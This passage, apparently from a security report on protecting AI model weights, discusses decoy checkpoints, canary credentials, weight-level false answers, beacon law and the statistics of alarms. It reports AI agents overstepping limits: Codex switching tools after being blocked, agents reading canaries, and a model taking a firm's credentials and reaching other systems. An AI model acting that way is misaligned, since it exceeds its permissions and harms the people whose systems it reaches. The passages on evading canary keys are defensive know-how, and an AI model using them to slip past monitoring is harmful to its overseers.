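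An ordinary mark may therefore vanish when a thief removes the model's refusals, but a developer that anticipates this edit can train in a mark that appears because of it. Paying customers would almost never see such a mark. It would also stay hidden if the thief ran the weights unchanged, so the developer would probably want a second, ordinary mark for that case. The experiment covered one model and one kind of edit, and did not test whether a model can carry both marks.

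### False content in the weights

Russinovich designed his method mainly to make a model unreliable after someone removes its refusals. He points out that released weights send the developer no reports on how people use them. An attacker can also discard any protection that runs outside the model, so he trains the model itself to give false answers.

Russinovich starts with a copy of the model whose refusals he has removed. This copy answers hazardous questions about chemistry and biology, then rewrites each answer so that it stays plausible but gets one critical element wrong, such as a quantity, a temperature or the order of the steps. He then trains the model to give these false answers under simulated abliteration, and otherwise to keep its normal refusals and harmless answers. Further training discourages the correct answers that still appear.

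Seven of the eight models he tested met his criteria. After abliteration, between 51 and 90 percent of their answers to new hazardous questions contained a fatal flaw, one that would make the procedure fail as written. This rate was 27 to 84 percentage points higher than for undefended models after the same kind of edit. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, made most of these judgements, so the figures depend partly on its accuracy.

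An attacker can recover some correct answers by asking the same question many times and choosing the most common value for each critical element. With 64 attempts per question, this method produced a fully usable procedure for 8 percent of questions on Qwen3-14B and 63 percent on the larger Qwen3.5-27B. An attacker can also train the stolen model on another model's answers. When Russinovich did this to the defended Qwen3-14B with answers to 100 questions, the share of fatally flawed answers fell from 83 to 30 percent.

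The method is less suited to stolen models than to openly released ones. It fails if the attacker can get a clean version of the same model, and a thief inside the developer's storage may find one among the earlier checkpoints. It also depends on the thief editing the weights. When Russinovich instead got round Qwen3-14B's refusals with a cleverly worded prompt, the model's answers were about as accurate as the original's.

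A decoy containing such a model would give the thief something useful, as any other working model would. The defended models kept most of their ordinary abilities, so a thief who wants help with programming would lose little. False content makes more sense as an extra protection in the real weights, although honest users may also get more wrong answers. One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, gave somewhat more wrong values in response to harmless laboratory questions even before anyone had removed its refusals.

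*HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) and *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describe traps for thieves who never obtain the files and instead train an imitation on answers from the model's public interface.

### The law on beacons

A beacon runs the developer's code on someone else's computer, possibly in another country. In the United States, the main law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation and knowingly sending code that intentionally damages one. Chesney (2019) writes in *Hackback Is Back* that it is unclear whether a beacon breaks the Act, and that fear of breaking it has deterred defenders from using beacons. A 2015 law included provisions on defensive measures, but he thinks their wording was too vague to settle the question.

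The *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act*, a 2017 bill in the U.S. Congress, would have made an explicit legal exception for code that sends back information about an intruder's location or identity. The exception covered only code that started on the defender's computer and that an unauthorised user then copied or removed. The code could not destroy data, impair the essential functions of the intruder's computer or deliberately create a way into it. A canary model that only looks up a name would probably have met these conditions.

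The exception never became law. The bill failed to get past committee in 2017 and again in 2019, according to Stener's *Delegating Hacking Back* (2026). She also notes that federal prosecutors have never brought a case over "hacking back", the usual term for a victim's attack on an intruder's computer. But she quotes a 2020 warning from the Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, that a victim who accesses, modifies or damages someone else's computer may break federal law whatever the motive, and perhaps state or foreign law too.

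The legality of a file that runs code after theft may depend on what the code does and where it runs. Falco and Lin (2018), in *Active Cyber Defense and Interpreting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, argue that a defender should be free to corrupt data that an intruder is pulling out of the defender's own system. They see a PDF that runs code on the intruder's machine as a bigger step, even if the code only sends a beacon. They knew of no court that had considered their argument, so even corrupting the data carries some legal uncertainty.

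A bare name lookup seems to be among the safer options, because the thief triggers it by loading the model and it neither reads the thief's files nor changes anything. Collecting details about the machine looks more like unauthorised access. Deleting or locking the stolen files would be riskier still, especially since the computer may belong to an innocent company that the thief has hacked. A developer cannot know which country the file will end up in, and even the 2017 bill urged defenders to take extreme care not to break other countries' laws.

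Identifiers in text and marks in a model's behaviour avoid most of this uncertainty, because they don't rely on the thief's computer contacting anyone. The developer or an AI service finds them by examining text or answers that the thief has sent out.

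## Fake credentials that raise an alarm when used

A developer can often catch an intruder earlier with a fake credential than with a fake checkpoint, because most intruders must collect credentials before they can reach the weights. A credential is anything that proves identity to a computer system, such as a password, a login session or an access key (a pair of codes that lets a program use a cloud service).

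### Why intruders look for credentials first

A stolen credential makes an intruder look like an employee, so the storage system sends them the file.

In many companies the most valuable credentials belong to Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing user accounts and computers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), a joint publication by six security agencies from five countries, describes an intruder's immediate objective as gaining control of the most privileged accounts. Those accounts give access to every system the directory manages, and often to the company's cloud services too.

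Cloud keys can be easier to find. The command-line tools for Amazon Web Services (AWS) store keys in a file with a standard name and location. Tracebit notes that malware called Kazuar can steal that file, and that other malware searches cloud machines for keys.

A canary key works only if the thief tries it. In a small test for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks online attacks, a researcher hid a fake AWS key in the source code of a shopping website and posted another on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Someone tried each key he planted, although the one on the website went untouched for three days. Automated scanners search public pages for keys all the time, so this test is weak evidence of what a careful intruder inside a private network would do.

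### How a canary key works

To make a canary key for AWS, the defender creates a user in an AWS account, denies it all useful permissions and issues it an access key. The key is genuine, so AWS accepts it but refuses almost every request. AWS records most requests in its activity log, CloudTrail. A program monitors the log for the fake user and, usually within minutes, sends the security team an alert containing the thief's network address and the function they tried to use.

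AWS does not let the defender block the request that identifies a key's owner. A thief would naturally try this request first, since it changes nothing and works with any valid key. AWS also logs it, so even this cautious test is enough to set off the alarm.

The defender should plant a different key in each place. If a key that exists only on one build server turns up in the log, the team knows which server to investigate. Tracebit recommends putting the machine's name in the fake user's name, but warns that anyone holding the key can read that name. It also advises adding a rule that explicitly denies the fake user all access, because a user with no permissions of its own may still gain some through a rule attached to another resource.

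Companies have made such keys in bulk for years. *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens* (Bourke and Grzelak, 2018), by two security staff at the software company Atlassian, describes a system for issuing and deploying them automatically.

An AI developer could plant canary keys in the launch scripts of old training jobs, in its build system's secret store and on researchers' laptops. The keys could be labeled to suggest that they give access to a backup of the checkpoints. A key planted on a laptop should not be the default one, or the owner will use it by mistake. An internal AI agent that hits a permission error might also try any key it can find, so its instructions and permissions should keep it away from the planted ones.

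### Decoy accounts in a company directory

Active Directory lets every user look up a great deal about other accounts and machines. Intruders use this to list the whole directory, often with a tool that collects everything at once, and then search the results for weak accounts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend adding fake entries, which they call canary objects, to detect this.

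The defender denies everyone permission to read the fake entry and turns on logging of failed attempts. When an intruder's tool tries to read the entry's details, the directory blocks and logs the attempt. The monitoring system raises an alert when the entry's unique identifier appears in the log.

This helps because many attacks on the directory look like ordinary work. In one called Kerberoasting, the intruder requests an access ticket for a service account, which any user may do. The directory encrypts part of the ticket using the account's password, so the intruder can guess the password offline. Thousands of legitimate requests produce the same log entries. A defender can look for unusual patterns among them, but an attempt to read a fake directory entry is suspicious by itself, whatever tool the intruder uses.

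The agencies, which include the American and British ones that deal with state hackers, call canary objects "an effective technique", whereas RAND notes that many experts doubt honeypots. However, the guide gives no detection figures, and it lists only three of its 17 attack techniques as detectable with canary objects.

They also acknowledge that an intruder who targets only one or a few accounts will probably never read the fake entries. This could be a serious gap at an AI developer, because engineers' names often appear on published papers, and a thief can choose a likely person from the author list and target that person's account.

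### The Grafana Labs incident

The best-documented success of canary keys is at Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems. Most of its code is public, and outsiders can propose changes to it on GitHub. GitHub can then run an automated series of steps, called a workflow, to check the proposal.

On 25 April 2025 an employee's change gave one of these workflows access to the company's secrets, such as its keys and tokens, when it ran outsiders' proposals. The changed workflow also inserted the name of the outsider's branch (their copy of the code under revision) into a command, so anyone could put a command of their own in a branch name and Grafana's workflow would run it.

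A security researcher reported the flaw through the company's reward programme, but staff did not see it in time. The attacker found the same flaw with Gato-X, a tool that searches for unsafe workflows. Their branch name made the workflow download a script that collected the secrets and saved them in an encrypted file. Grafana Labs' *Grafana security update* (2025) explains that the attacker deleted their copy of the code to hide the attack, then used a stolen credential to repeat it on four more of the company's repositories.

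Some of the stolen secrets were canary keys. The attacker ran TruffleHog, a tool that finds credentials and tests whether they still work, on what they had taken. TruffleHog sent AWS the request that asks whose key this is. Thinkst, which had issued the key, saw the request in its log and sent an alert to Grafana's Slack, the company's chat system. Two members of the security team noticed it on a Saturday morning. Andersson and Moore, in *Lessons from that security incident when everything went wrong*, give these times:

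| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 April, 17:52 | Grafana applies the unsafe change |
| 26 April, 04:30 | The attacker starts stealing secrets |
| 06:15 | The attacker tests the stolen keys and the alert goes out |
| 08:00 | The security team formally opens an incident |
| 11:00 | The team knows the full extent of the theft |

The team disabled all workflows in its public repositories, replaced the exposed credentials and paused software releases. It could also tell from the alert where the attacker had got in, because it had planted some keys for the whole organisation and others in single repositories. The investigation ended on 12 May. Grafana Labs confirmed that the attacker had accessed some credentials and a repository of internal tools, but had not changed any code, entered the production systems or seen customer data.

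Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) claims that the company contained the intrusion "within minutes". According to Andersson and Moore, the alert came an hour and three quarters after the theft began, and the team took another hour and three quarters to open an incident. The claim is therefore hard to accept, unless the company counted from when the team started work.

That was still fast for this kind of attack. Grafana suspected that the attacker was collecting credentials for later use, and cited the security company Mandiant's average of 11 days between theft and use. The tests also looked like normal logins in the logs, so the team might have missed them without the canary. The same speed might not be enough to stop a weight thief. If one of the stolen credentials had opened a weight store, the attacker could have copied 1.6 terabytes between 04:30 and 08:00 over a one-gigabit-per-second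 connection.

The alarm also depended on the attacker choosing to test the keys, and Moore says the company got "a tiny bit lucky" there. An attacker who picked out one real credential and used only that would not have triggered it.

Grafana Labs says it has planted tens of thousands of canary tokens. Early on, several employees set off alarms just by looking around, so the company told staff about the tokens and now recommends listing their common names and locations on an internal website. This reduces false alarms but goes against RAND's advice to keep most employees uninformed. RAND's approach seems better for protecting weights, even if the security team must answer more false alarms.

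### The CircleCI breach

In the CircleCI breach, a canary key alerted a customer before CircleCI knew anything was wrong. CircleCI tests and releases software for other companies and stores the keys this requires. An intruder copied many of these keys on 22 December 2022, according to CircleCI (2023).

Daniel Hückmann, a security engineer, had put a Thinkst canary key in his CircleCI account. *Supply chain security incident at CircleCI* (Moisset, 2023) reports that Hückmann received an email alert on 27 December, and SC Media (2023) also reports that someone used the key that day. CircleCI first learned of suspicious activity two days later and warned its customers on 4 January. Hückmann then published the network address from his alert so that other customers could search their logs for it. The Stack (2023) reports that canary tokens had also alerted other customers to misuse of AWS credentials.

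CircleCI credits the detection of the breach to a customer who noticed suspicious use of a GitHub token, and its report does not mention canaries. Tracebit has written that canary credentials led to the detection, which overstates their role. The key alerted Hückmann to a problem eight days before CircleCI disclosed it.

AI developers also store keys with suppliers whose systems they cannot monitor. Adding a canary key to the real ones costs almost nothing and may reveal a breach before the supplier discloses it. In Hückmann's case, though, the alert came five days after the theft. A thief who had also taken a working key to stored model weights could have used it in the meantime.

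### Keys that a thief can recognise

Thieves can now recognise the most common free canary keys without using them. In 2023, the researcher Tal Be'ery discovered that an AWS key's identifier contains the number of the AWS account that issued the key. *Research Uncovers AWS Account Numbers Hidden in Access Keys* (Leon, 2024) describes how Truffle Security added this discovery to its tool TruffleHog.

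The company then looked for canary keys from canarytokens.org, a free service that Thinkst runs. Ayrey (2024), in *TruffleHog Now Detects AWS Canaries without setting them off*, reports that the company sampled about 500 keys in public code and found that roughly half a dozen accounts had issued them all. TruffleHog can therefore compare a key's account number with a short list and, if it matches, skip the test, so that no request reaches AWS to create a log entry and set off the alarm.

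A thief could already recognize these keys because the user's full name in AWS included "canarytokens.com". But the only way to see that name was to ask AWS whose key it was, which set off the alarm. With the new method, a thief can recognize the key before doing anything that could set off the alarm.

Ayrey argues that attackers would have worked this out anyway, and that defenders benefit because they can search their own code for real keys without setting off their canaries. Both points are fair, but owners of the free keys still lost some protection. KeyHog, another tool that searches for credentials, now recognises known canary accounts too. Thieves routinely test credentials with such tools. Brosnan's *Sniffing out TruffleHog in AWS* connects this practice with the 2025 attack on customers of Salesloft Drift, a sales chat product.

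The Grafana incident happened more than a year after Truffle Security published its method. Grafana had moved to Thinkst's paid service, whose accounts Truffle Security deliberately leaves off its list. If Grafana had still been using free keys, TruffleHog would have recognised the canaries, and the attacker would probably have drawn no further attention that morning.

Thieves can recognise free canary keys because thousands of users share the few accounts that issue them. A company can avoid this by issuing its own keys. Tracebit adds that a thief can compare a key's account number with those in other keys and files on the same network, so a key from the company's own account is more believable than one from an outside supplier. Thinkst's *Introducing the AWS Infrastructure Canarytoken* (2025) describes a product that places decoys in the customer's own AWS account, with names that fit the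 real resources there. A frontier developer has enough cloud engineers to make its own canary keys. It should issue them from a separate account, because a mistake in a key's permissions could otherwise give a thief access to something real. Real configuration files should also mention that account, so that a thief who compares account numbers finds a match.

### Uses that the log missed

A thief could also avoid the alarm by exploiting gaps in Amazon's logging. CloudTrail did not record requests to a few AWS functions, and some of their error messages revealed which account a key belonged to. By calling such a function, the thief could identify a canary key without alerting its owner.

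Amazon closed some of these gaps, but it keeps adding functions. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* describes a fix that does not depend on finding every gap. AWS can also produce a report of when each key was last used. Thinkst regularly compares this report with the log and raises an alert if the report shows a more recent use.

AWS produces a new report only every four hours, so the alert can come up to four hours late. The report also omits the thief's network address and the exact function they used. Thinkst still argues that such an alert is especially worrying, because someone who uses only unlogged functions is probably trying to avoid detection.

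The fix covers only long-lived keys, which work until someone cancels them. The report does not cover AWS's temporary credentials, which expire after at most 36 hours. If a thief uses a temporary canary, investigators know it was stolen within the last 36 hours. But if the thief waits 11 days, Mandiant's average, the canary will already have expired. Long-lived keys therefore seem better for most places, except where every real credential is temporary and a permanent one would look odd.

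### Thieves who don't need to find a key

An intruder who already controls an account or machine with access to the weights has no reason to test unfamiliar keys. In the CircleCI theft, for example, malware on an engineer's laptop stole a login session that had already passed two-factor authentication, so the thief could act as that engineer from another computer. The engineer's job included creating access tokens for production systems, so the thief did not have to search for any. The stolen data was encrypted, but the thief took the encryption keys from a running program. The canary key had no effect until the thief tried the credentials they had already stolen.

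Grafana Labs had a similar experience a year after its success. On 11 May 2026, malicious code in TanStack, a set of tools for building websites, stole credentials from machines that ran Grafana's workflows. The company noticed the same day and replaced the credentials, but it missed one, which the thief used to copy all of the company's repositories, starting on 14 May. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) records that the security team found out from a ransom demand, 43 hours after the copying began. Neither this review nor Grafana Labs' May update (2026) mentions a canary alarm. One may have gone off without the company reporting it, but the thief did not need to try other credentials because the stolen one already opened the repositories.

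At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a researcher's open session on a training cluster, or control of a serving machine. Cloud machines often receive temporary credentials automatically, so an intruder who controls one can use its permissions without opening a key file. More canary keys would not help much in these cases. After the breach, CircleCI cut the number of employees with access to production systems and added identity checks for those who kept it, which makes a stolen session less useful.

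## What an alarm proves and what silence proves

The case for decoys rests on four premises:

1. No honest user touches a decoy.
2. A touch therefore means an intruder.
3. An intruder will probably touch a decoy.
4. Somebody will see the alert and act in time.

All four have exceptions. Decoys can still be useful, but a developer needs to know roughly how common the exceptions are before it can draw conclusions from an alarm or from the lack of one.

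### Innocent touches

Backup software, security scanners and search indexing can all open a decoy file even though it has no business purpose, and a curious employee may open a decoy folder because its name looks interesting. Some writers nevertheless treat any contact with a decoy as suspicious by definition. Spitzner wrote in 2003 that a honeypot's value "lies in being probed, attacked, or compromised", and *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018) infers that any activity on one is suspect by nature. *PHANTOM* (2026), which describes a way to generate fake credentials, calls any contact with a decoy an "unambiguous policy violation".

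In *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection*, Ben Salem (2012) measured how often this happens. She asked 52 computer science students to plant decoy documents on their own computers and recorded every access for about a week. She ignored the first hour, when the students were still moving and renaming the files.

| Decoys per person | People | Accidental accesses | Accesses per 100 decoys |
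|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 13 | 6 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 13 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 13 | 24 | 4.6 |

The students knew which files were fake and still accessed them 41 times. Media players probably caused some of these accesses when they scanned the music folder for new songs. Many others happened in the downloads folder, where browsers save files by default. Accesses grew faster than the number of decoys, though one person made nine of the 24 accesses in the last group.

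Ben Salem reports an average of less than one false alarm per user per week, which she calls encouraging. That may be fine for one person's computer, but a company with 1,000 employees would get about 800 a week. Allure Security Technology, which combined decoy touches with a profile of each user's normal activity, reported a similar rate of one false alarm per 40-hour work week, with a 95 percent chance of detecting an intruder within 15 minutes. The figures come from 160 legitimate users and 22 simulated intruders.

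These decoys sat among files that people and programs open all day. A restricted weight store has far fewer users, so innocent access to a decoy there should be much rarer. AI developers do not seem to have published any figures, however.

AI agents could push the rate back up. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal platform. If that many run all month, they add up to 900,000 agent-days. Even at one innocent touch per million agent-days, the chance of at least one in any given month would be roughly 60 percent. Keeping that chance at 2 percent would require a rate of about one touch per 45 million agent-days. Most of these agents probably can't reach the weight store, but many more may be able to reach a canary key.

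Agents also tend to look around more than people do. In *New Features*, a Tracebit product announcement, Smith (2026) writes that coding agents on engineers' laptops "read everything they can reach, including canaries". Security teams ask Tracebit whether an alert came from a developer's agent or an attacker's.

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) reports that, in one week of data from June 2026, coding agents set off detection rules that the security company had written for intruders. Measured by machines affected, 56 percent of the blocked activity involved access to credentials. In one case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a program and switched to another tool when Sophos' software blocked the first. Sophos calls the data a first, short sample, and the rules were not decoys, but the same persistence could lead an agent to try a canary key.

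The number of reads is also likely to grow. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that experiments per active experimenter had reached a record in August. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, although available computing power had also grown.

A developer would want to know about an agent that does real harm, even if nobody is using it to steal weights. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a test in which code from one of Anthropic's models took a security company's credentials and reached further systems, apparently because the model was pursuing its assigned task.

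To reduce false alarms, Tracebit labels alerts that involve an approved agent and teaches those agents to avoid canaries, but an intruder who takes over such an agent may benefit from both measures. It seems better to deny most agents access to the part of the network that holds weights, and to keep decoys out of the places where the remaining agents work.

### What an alarm means

Even rare innocent touches can outnumber touches by intruders, because intrusions are rare too. Suppose, for illustration, that each month has a 1 percent chance of an intrusion and a 2 percent chance of an innocent touch, and that an intruder touches a decoy 30 percent of the time. In 10,000 months there would be 100 intrusions, 30 of which would set off the alarm, and 200 innocent touches. Intruders would cause only 30 of the 230 alarms, so the chance that an intruder caused any given alarm would be about 13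 percent.

If the monthly chance of an innocent touch is 0.1 percent, there are only 10 innocent touches in the same period. An intruder then causes 30 of the 40 alarms, or 75 percent. As long as innocent touches are rare, the general rule is

chance that an alarm is real = (i × t) / (i × t + f),

where i is the monthly chance of intrusion, t is the chance that an intruder touches a decoy, and f is the monthly chance of an innocent touch. A developer can measure f by planting decoys and waiting. It can only guess at i.

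An alarm that raises the chance of an intrusion from 1 percent to 13 percent is still useful, and because it goes off only about once in three and a half years, the security team can investigate every time. The second premise is wrong, but the error matters little while alarms are rare. It matters much more at a developer whose agents cause an innocent touch in 60 percent of months. With the other numbers unchanged, an alarm there would raise the chance of an intrusion only from 1 percent to 1.2 percent.

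Investigators can also look for a second sign. In the example with 2 percent innocent touches, a touch is 15 times as likely when there is an intruder as when there is not. A second sign of the same strength would raise the chance of intrusion from 13 percent to about 69 percent, provided the two signs are independent. Touches on two decoy files are not independent if the same backup program reads both, so the second decoy should be of another kind, such as a canary key in a different system.

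A second signal may help less in practice. Ben Salem first looked for unusual searching and then used decoy touches to check whether it was hostile, which lowered her false alarm rate only from 1.12 to 0.77 percent. In *Bait and Snitch*, Voris, Jermyn and colleagues argue that honest users remember which items are fake, and their method raises an alarm only after a certain number of touches. This would filter out a single mistaken click, but it seems too slow for weights because the next file the thief opens may be the real one.

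### Whether the thief reaches a decoy first

Suppose a store holds n decoys and one real checkpoint, and a thief who cannot tell them apart opens them in random order. The real checkpoint is equally likely to be in any of the n + 1 positions, so it comes first with probability 1/(n + 1). The thief therefore opens at least one decoy before the real checkpoint with probability n/(n + 1), which is 75 percent for three decoys.

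A thief may recognise some decoys and skip them. Let r be the chance of recognising any one decoy. If the real copy comes after k decoys, the thief has to recognise all k of them, which has probability r^k. Averaging over the n + 1 positions gives the chance that the thief reaches the real copy without touching a decoy:

(1 + r + r^2 + … + r^n) / (n + 1) = (1 − r^(n+1)) / ((n + 1)(1 − r)).

The table below shows the chance of catching the thief, which is 1 minus this result.

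| Decoys | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | Thief knows the real path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| 3 | 75% | 53% | 14% | 0% |
| 10 | 91% | 82% | 38% | 0% |
| 30 | 97% | 94% | 69% | 0% |

The formula assumes that the thief judges each decoy separately, which is why thirty decoys appear to work fairly well even against a thief who recognises nine out of ten. If all the decoys share a flaw, as the free AWS canary keys did, a thief who spots it recognises all of them. If the thief has a 90 percent chance of spotting the flaw, three decoys catch the thief 7.5 percent of the time, and thirty do so less than 10 percent of the time. Against a skilled thief, a few decoys made in different ways are therefore more useful than many copies of the same one.

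The formula also assumes that the thief never mistakes the real weights for a decoy. *Rouxii* (2026) tested AI hacking agents on one genuine remote-login service, which they wrongly called a honeypot in 0.7 to 19 percent of their verdicts, depending on the agent. If a thief wrongly rejected the real weights 19 percent of the time, their chance of getting past three decoys at r = 0.5 and taking the weights would fall from 47 to 38 percent. However, the agent set up to look for deception had the lowest error rate, so a careful thief may make this mistake less often.

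### How many decoys to place

Each extra decoy raises the chance of catching a thief by less than the one before. If the thief cannot recognise decoys, the second adds 17 percentage points and the tenth adds less than one. Each decoy also adds false alarms from innocent touches. Suppose that each month there is a 1 percent chance of a thief who searches in random order, and a 0.1 percent chance of an innocent touch on each decoy. The chance that an alarm is real then falls from 83 percent with one decoy to 71 percent with three, 48 percent with ten and 24 percent with thirty.

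Ben Salem judged that 20 decoys on a personal computer best balanced catching intruders against bothering the owner. Location also made a large difference. In her experiments, 28 simulated intruders and no owners touched a decoy in one location, while owners touched decoys in four other locations several times and no intruders did. A developer could run the same test and move any decoy that its own staff keep finding.

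*Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation* (Reti, Elzer and colleagues, 2023) tested different numbers of honeypots on simulated networks with three valuable machines. The standard attacker picked machines at random and lost as soon as it broke into a honeypot. Two honeypots lowered its chance of reaching at least one valuable machine from 82 to 55 percent, and of reaching all three from 41 to 5 percent.

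Simple counting gives almost the same answer. If three real targets and two decoys come in random order, the first is real with probability 3/5, and all three real ones come before either decoy with probability 1/10. Multiplying the original 82 and 41 percent by these fractions gives 49 and 4 percent. The simulation therefore adds little evidence about real attackers, and Reti and colleagues warn that the results apply only to their settings. The simulation does illustrate that decoys work much better against an attacker who needs several targets than against one who needs a single target.

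*WiP* (2024) describes an experiment in which students played bankers who could earn a larger commission by improperly sending loan customers to a private lender. Fake requests made up 20 percent of the list, and the researchers detected all of the misuse. Repeated misuse probably helped, since somebody who misuses ten random items from such a list has an 89 percent chance of picking at least one fake. A weight thief may need only one checkpoint, and the chance of picking a fake with a single item is 20 percent.

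These calculations ignore how a thief might respond to the decoys. Game theory, the study of choices by people who anticipate each other, can include this. In a very simple game, the thief can open one of n + 1 identical-looking checkpoints or leave. They gain V if it is the real one and lose L if it is a decoy. Opening one is worthwhile on average if

V/(n + 1) > nL/(n + 1), which simplifies to V > nL.

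If a thief values getting the weights ten times as much as not getting caught, eleven decoys make a random search a losing bet. The thief may then give up or try harder to find the real path. A thief who loses almost nothing by getting caught would search anyway.

*Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (Zhu, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) surveys more detailed models. In one type, called a hypergame, each side acts on its own perception of the game, which may be wrong. For example, a thief who believes half the checkpoints are fake may give up even if all of them are real. Reti and colleagues mention a related proposal to make real systems look like honeypots. A developer could try this with real weights, but its own staff would still have to be able to find them.

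To calculate the best number of decoys from such models, a developer needs figures for the thief's gains, losses and beliefs, which it can hardly know. The models are more useful for general advice, such as avoiding a fixed pattern when placing decoys. If there is one in every backup folder, for example, a thief who learns the pattern can avoid them all.

### Whether someone acts in time

Decoys stop a theft only if the thief touches one, somebody notices the alert, and the response comes before the copy is complete. If the chances of these are 75, 90 and 50 percent, decoys stop about 34 percent of thefts. Adding decoys raises only the first chance, so it can't bring the total above 45 percent, and the developer would gain more from a faster response or a slower outgoing connection. Smith writes that AI attackers can go from first access to administrator rights in minutes, which would leave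 a human team very little time.

Frequent harmless access to a decoy slows the response further. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* reports that when a tool for finding exposed credentials produces too many false alarms, developers trust its alerts less and take longer to fix real problems.

An attacker can also cause false alarms deliberately. Researchers have studied this with honeywords, decoy passwords that a website stores alongside each user's real one. An attempt to log in with a honeyword suggests that somebody has stolen the password file. *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (2023) warns that repeated false alarms might lead a site to ignore the defence or switch it off. A thief seeking model weights who has recognised one decoy could similarly keep triggering it from a hijacked account until the team mutes the alarm, though this is risky because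 even the first alarm may expose the account. If a decoy often triggers alarms, the team should find out why and move it rather than mute it.

Decoy checkpoints share another trade-off with honeywords. If honeywords look unlike the real password, users rarely enter them by mistake, but they detect fewer attacks. Similarly, a decoy checkpoint that looks like the developer's newest model may attract more thieves, but also more of the developer's own researchers.

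The response can depend on how likely the alarm is to be real. Honeyword researchers have proposed responses ranging from letting the login proceed to shutting down the whole system. At a 13 percent chance of intrusion, blocking only large outgoing transfers seems proportionate. At 75 percent, disconnecting the account at once seems justified, even though it would interrupt innocent work one time in four.

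### What silence means

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that someone has stolen its weights, and no decoy has raised an alarm. If decoys catch 30 percent of thieves, 7 of every 100 such developers would have suffered a silent theft and 90 no theft at all. The chance of theft falls to 7/97, or 7.2 percent. If decoys catch 90 percent, it falls to 1.1 percent. With a prior chance p and a catch rate c, the rule is

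chance of theft after silence = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc).

The three decoys in the earlier table catch 14 percent of thieves when r is 0.9. Silence from them lowers the estimated chance of theft only from 10 to 8.7 percent. Silence therefore reassures a developer only to the extent that the developer knows the catch rate. The developer can't learn that rate from silence, because a decoy stays quiet both when there is no thief and when a thief avoids it.

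An average catch rate can also be misleading. Suppose half of all thieves know the real path and decoys catch 90 percent of the others. Silence then lowers the chance of theft from 10 to 5.8 percent, and if a theft happened despite the silence, there is a 91 percent chance that the thief knew the path. Waiting longer helps very little, because the remaining risk comes mostly from these better-informed thieves. Even if the decoys eventually caught every thief who had to search, the chance of theft would stay above 5 percent.

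The alarm may also be broken, perhaps because someone changed a logging setting or a canary key expired. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports on a British pilot project with 121 organisations and 14 suppliers of decoys. The NCSC concluded that badly configured tools may miss threats and create a false sense of security, and that the results are not easy to measure. If an alarm works only 80 percent of the time, a catch rate of 90 percent drops to 72 percent, and the chance of theft after silence rises from 1.1 to 3 percent.

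The security team can check for broken alarms by regularly touching each decoy without warning the people on duty. To estimate the catch rate, it has to hire testers to try to steal the weights without knowing where the decoys are. A precise estimate takes many tests. If all of ten testers touch a decoy, the true rate could still be as low as 74 percent, because at that rate all ten would touch one about one time in twenty. All 40 of Ben Salem's simulated intruders touched a decoy, which supported only a claim of at least 90 percent. The estimate also applies only to thieves who search the way the testers did.

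## What experiments and company deployments have found

No AI developer seems to have published a test in which hired experts try to steal weights from a network with decoys. The closest evidence comes from experiments by researchers at the US National Security Agency (NSA), in which people attacked ordinary networks containing fake machines. There is less evidence from real companies, although the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has run trials with more than a hundred British organisations.

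### One team, four exercises

In *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter (2022) describes how she and her colleagues at the NSA started by following an established red team of three people. Organisations pay red teams to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. This team attacked a live research network four times, about six months apart, and thought aloud as they worked. They had to map the network and copy out anything of interest. The decoys were cheap, low-interaction machines, and the researchers told the team something different each time.

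| Exercise | Decoys present | What the team knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | nothing about decoys | 83 percent of their exploits went to decoys |
| 2 | yes | there were decoys, which had fooled them before | they became cautious but could not pick out the decoys |
| 3 | no | there were decoys (untrue) | they spent a long time looking and confidently labelled real machines as fake |
| 4 | yes | the product's user guide and marketing material | they avoided detection by using slower, older methods |

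In the first exercise, decoys made up only 19 percent of the machines on that part of the network, and the average decoy received about 21 times as many exploits (code that uses a flaw to break into a machine) as the average real machine. The team had targeted the machines that looked easiest to break into, which at the time were those running Windows XP.

That ratio probably exaggerates how attractive the decoys were. The team tended to blame failed exploits on their typing or their tools rather than suspect that the machine was a decoy, and people who think they mistyped usually try again. This hardly matters for an alarm, since one attempt is enough to trigger it.

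In the second exercise the team, which now knew about the decoys, avoided the Windows XP machines and concentrated on Windows 7, although both groups contained real machines and decoys. The team seems to have treated easy targets as bait. Intruders who expect traps may therefore avoid RAND's example of a decoy, fake weights on a poorly secured server, though it may still attract those who suspect nothing. A developer would do better to make some decoys look neglected and others look properly guarded.

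The fourth exercise had the most worrying result for defenders. Even with the manual, the team found the decoys harder to identify than they had expected. But they knew from the manual what set off an alert, so they could avoid one by sending no traffic over the network. Ferguson-Walter counts the slower pace as a win for the defender. It is one if somebody finds the intruder in the meantime, but delay matters less against an operator who has months to work.

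Three people are too few to support a general rate. The study also had no comparison group without decoys, and the team may have learned from earlier exercises.

### The Tularosa study

The researchers then designed a much larger experiment, the Tularosa Study, to correct those faults. They hired 139 professional testers from US companies, mostly in 2017. The testers averaged eight years' experience in computer security and four in breaking into networks. Each worked alone for a day on an identical copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. The researchers told them to act as a skilled group that already had a foothold, and to collect as much useful information as possible without spoiling later operations.

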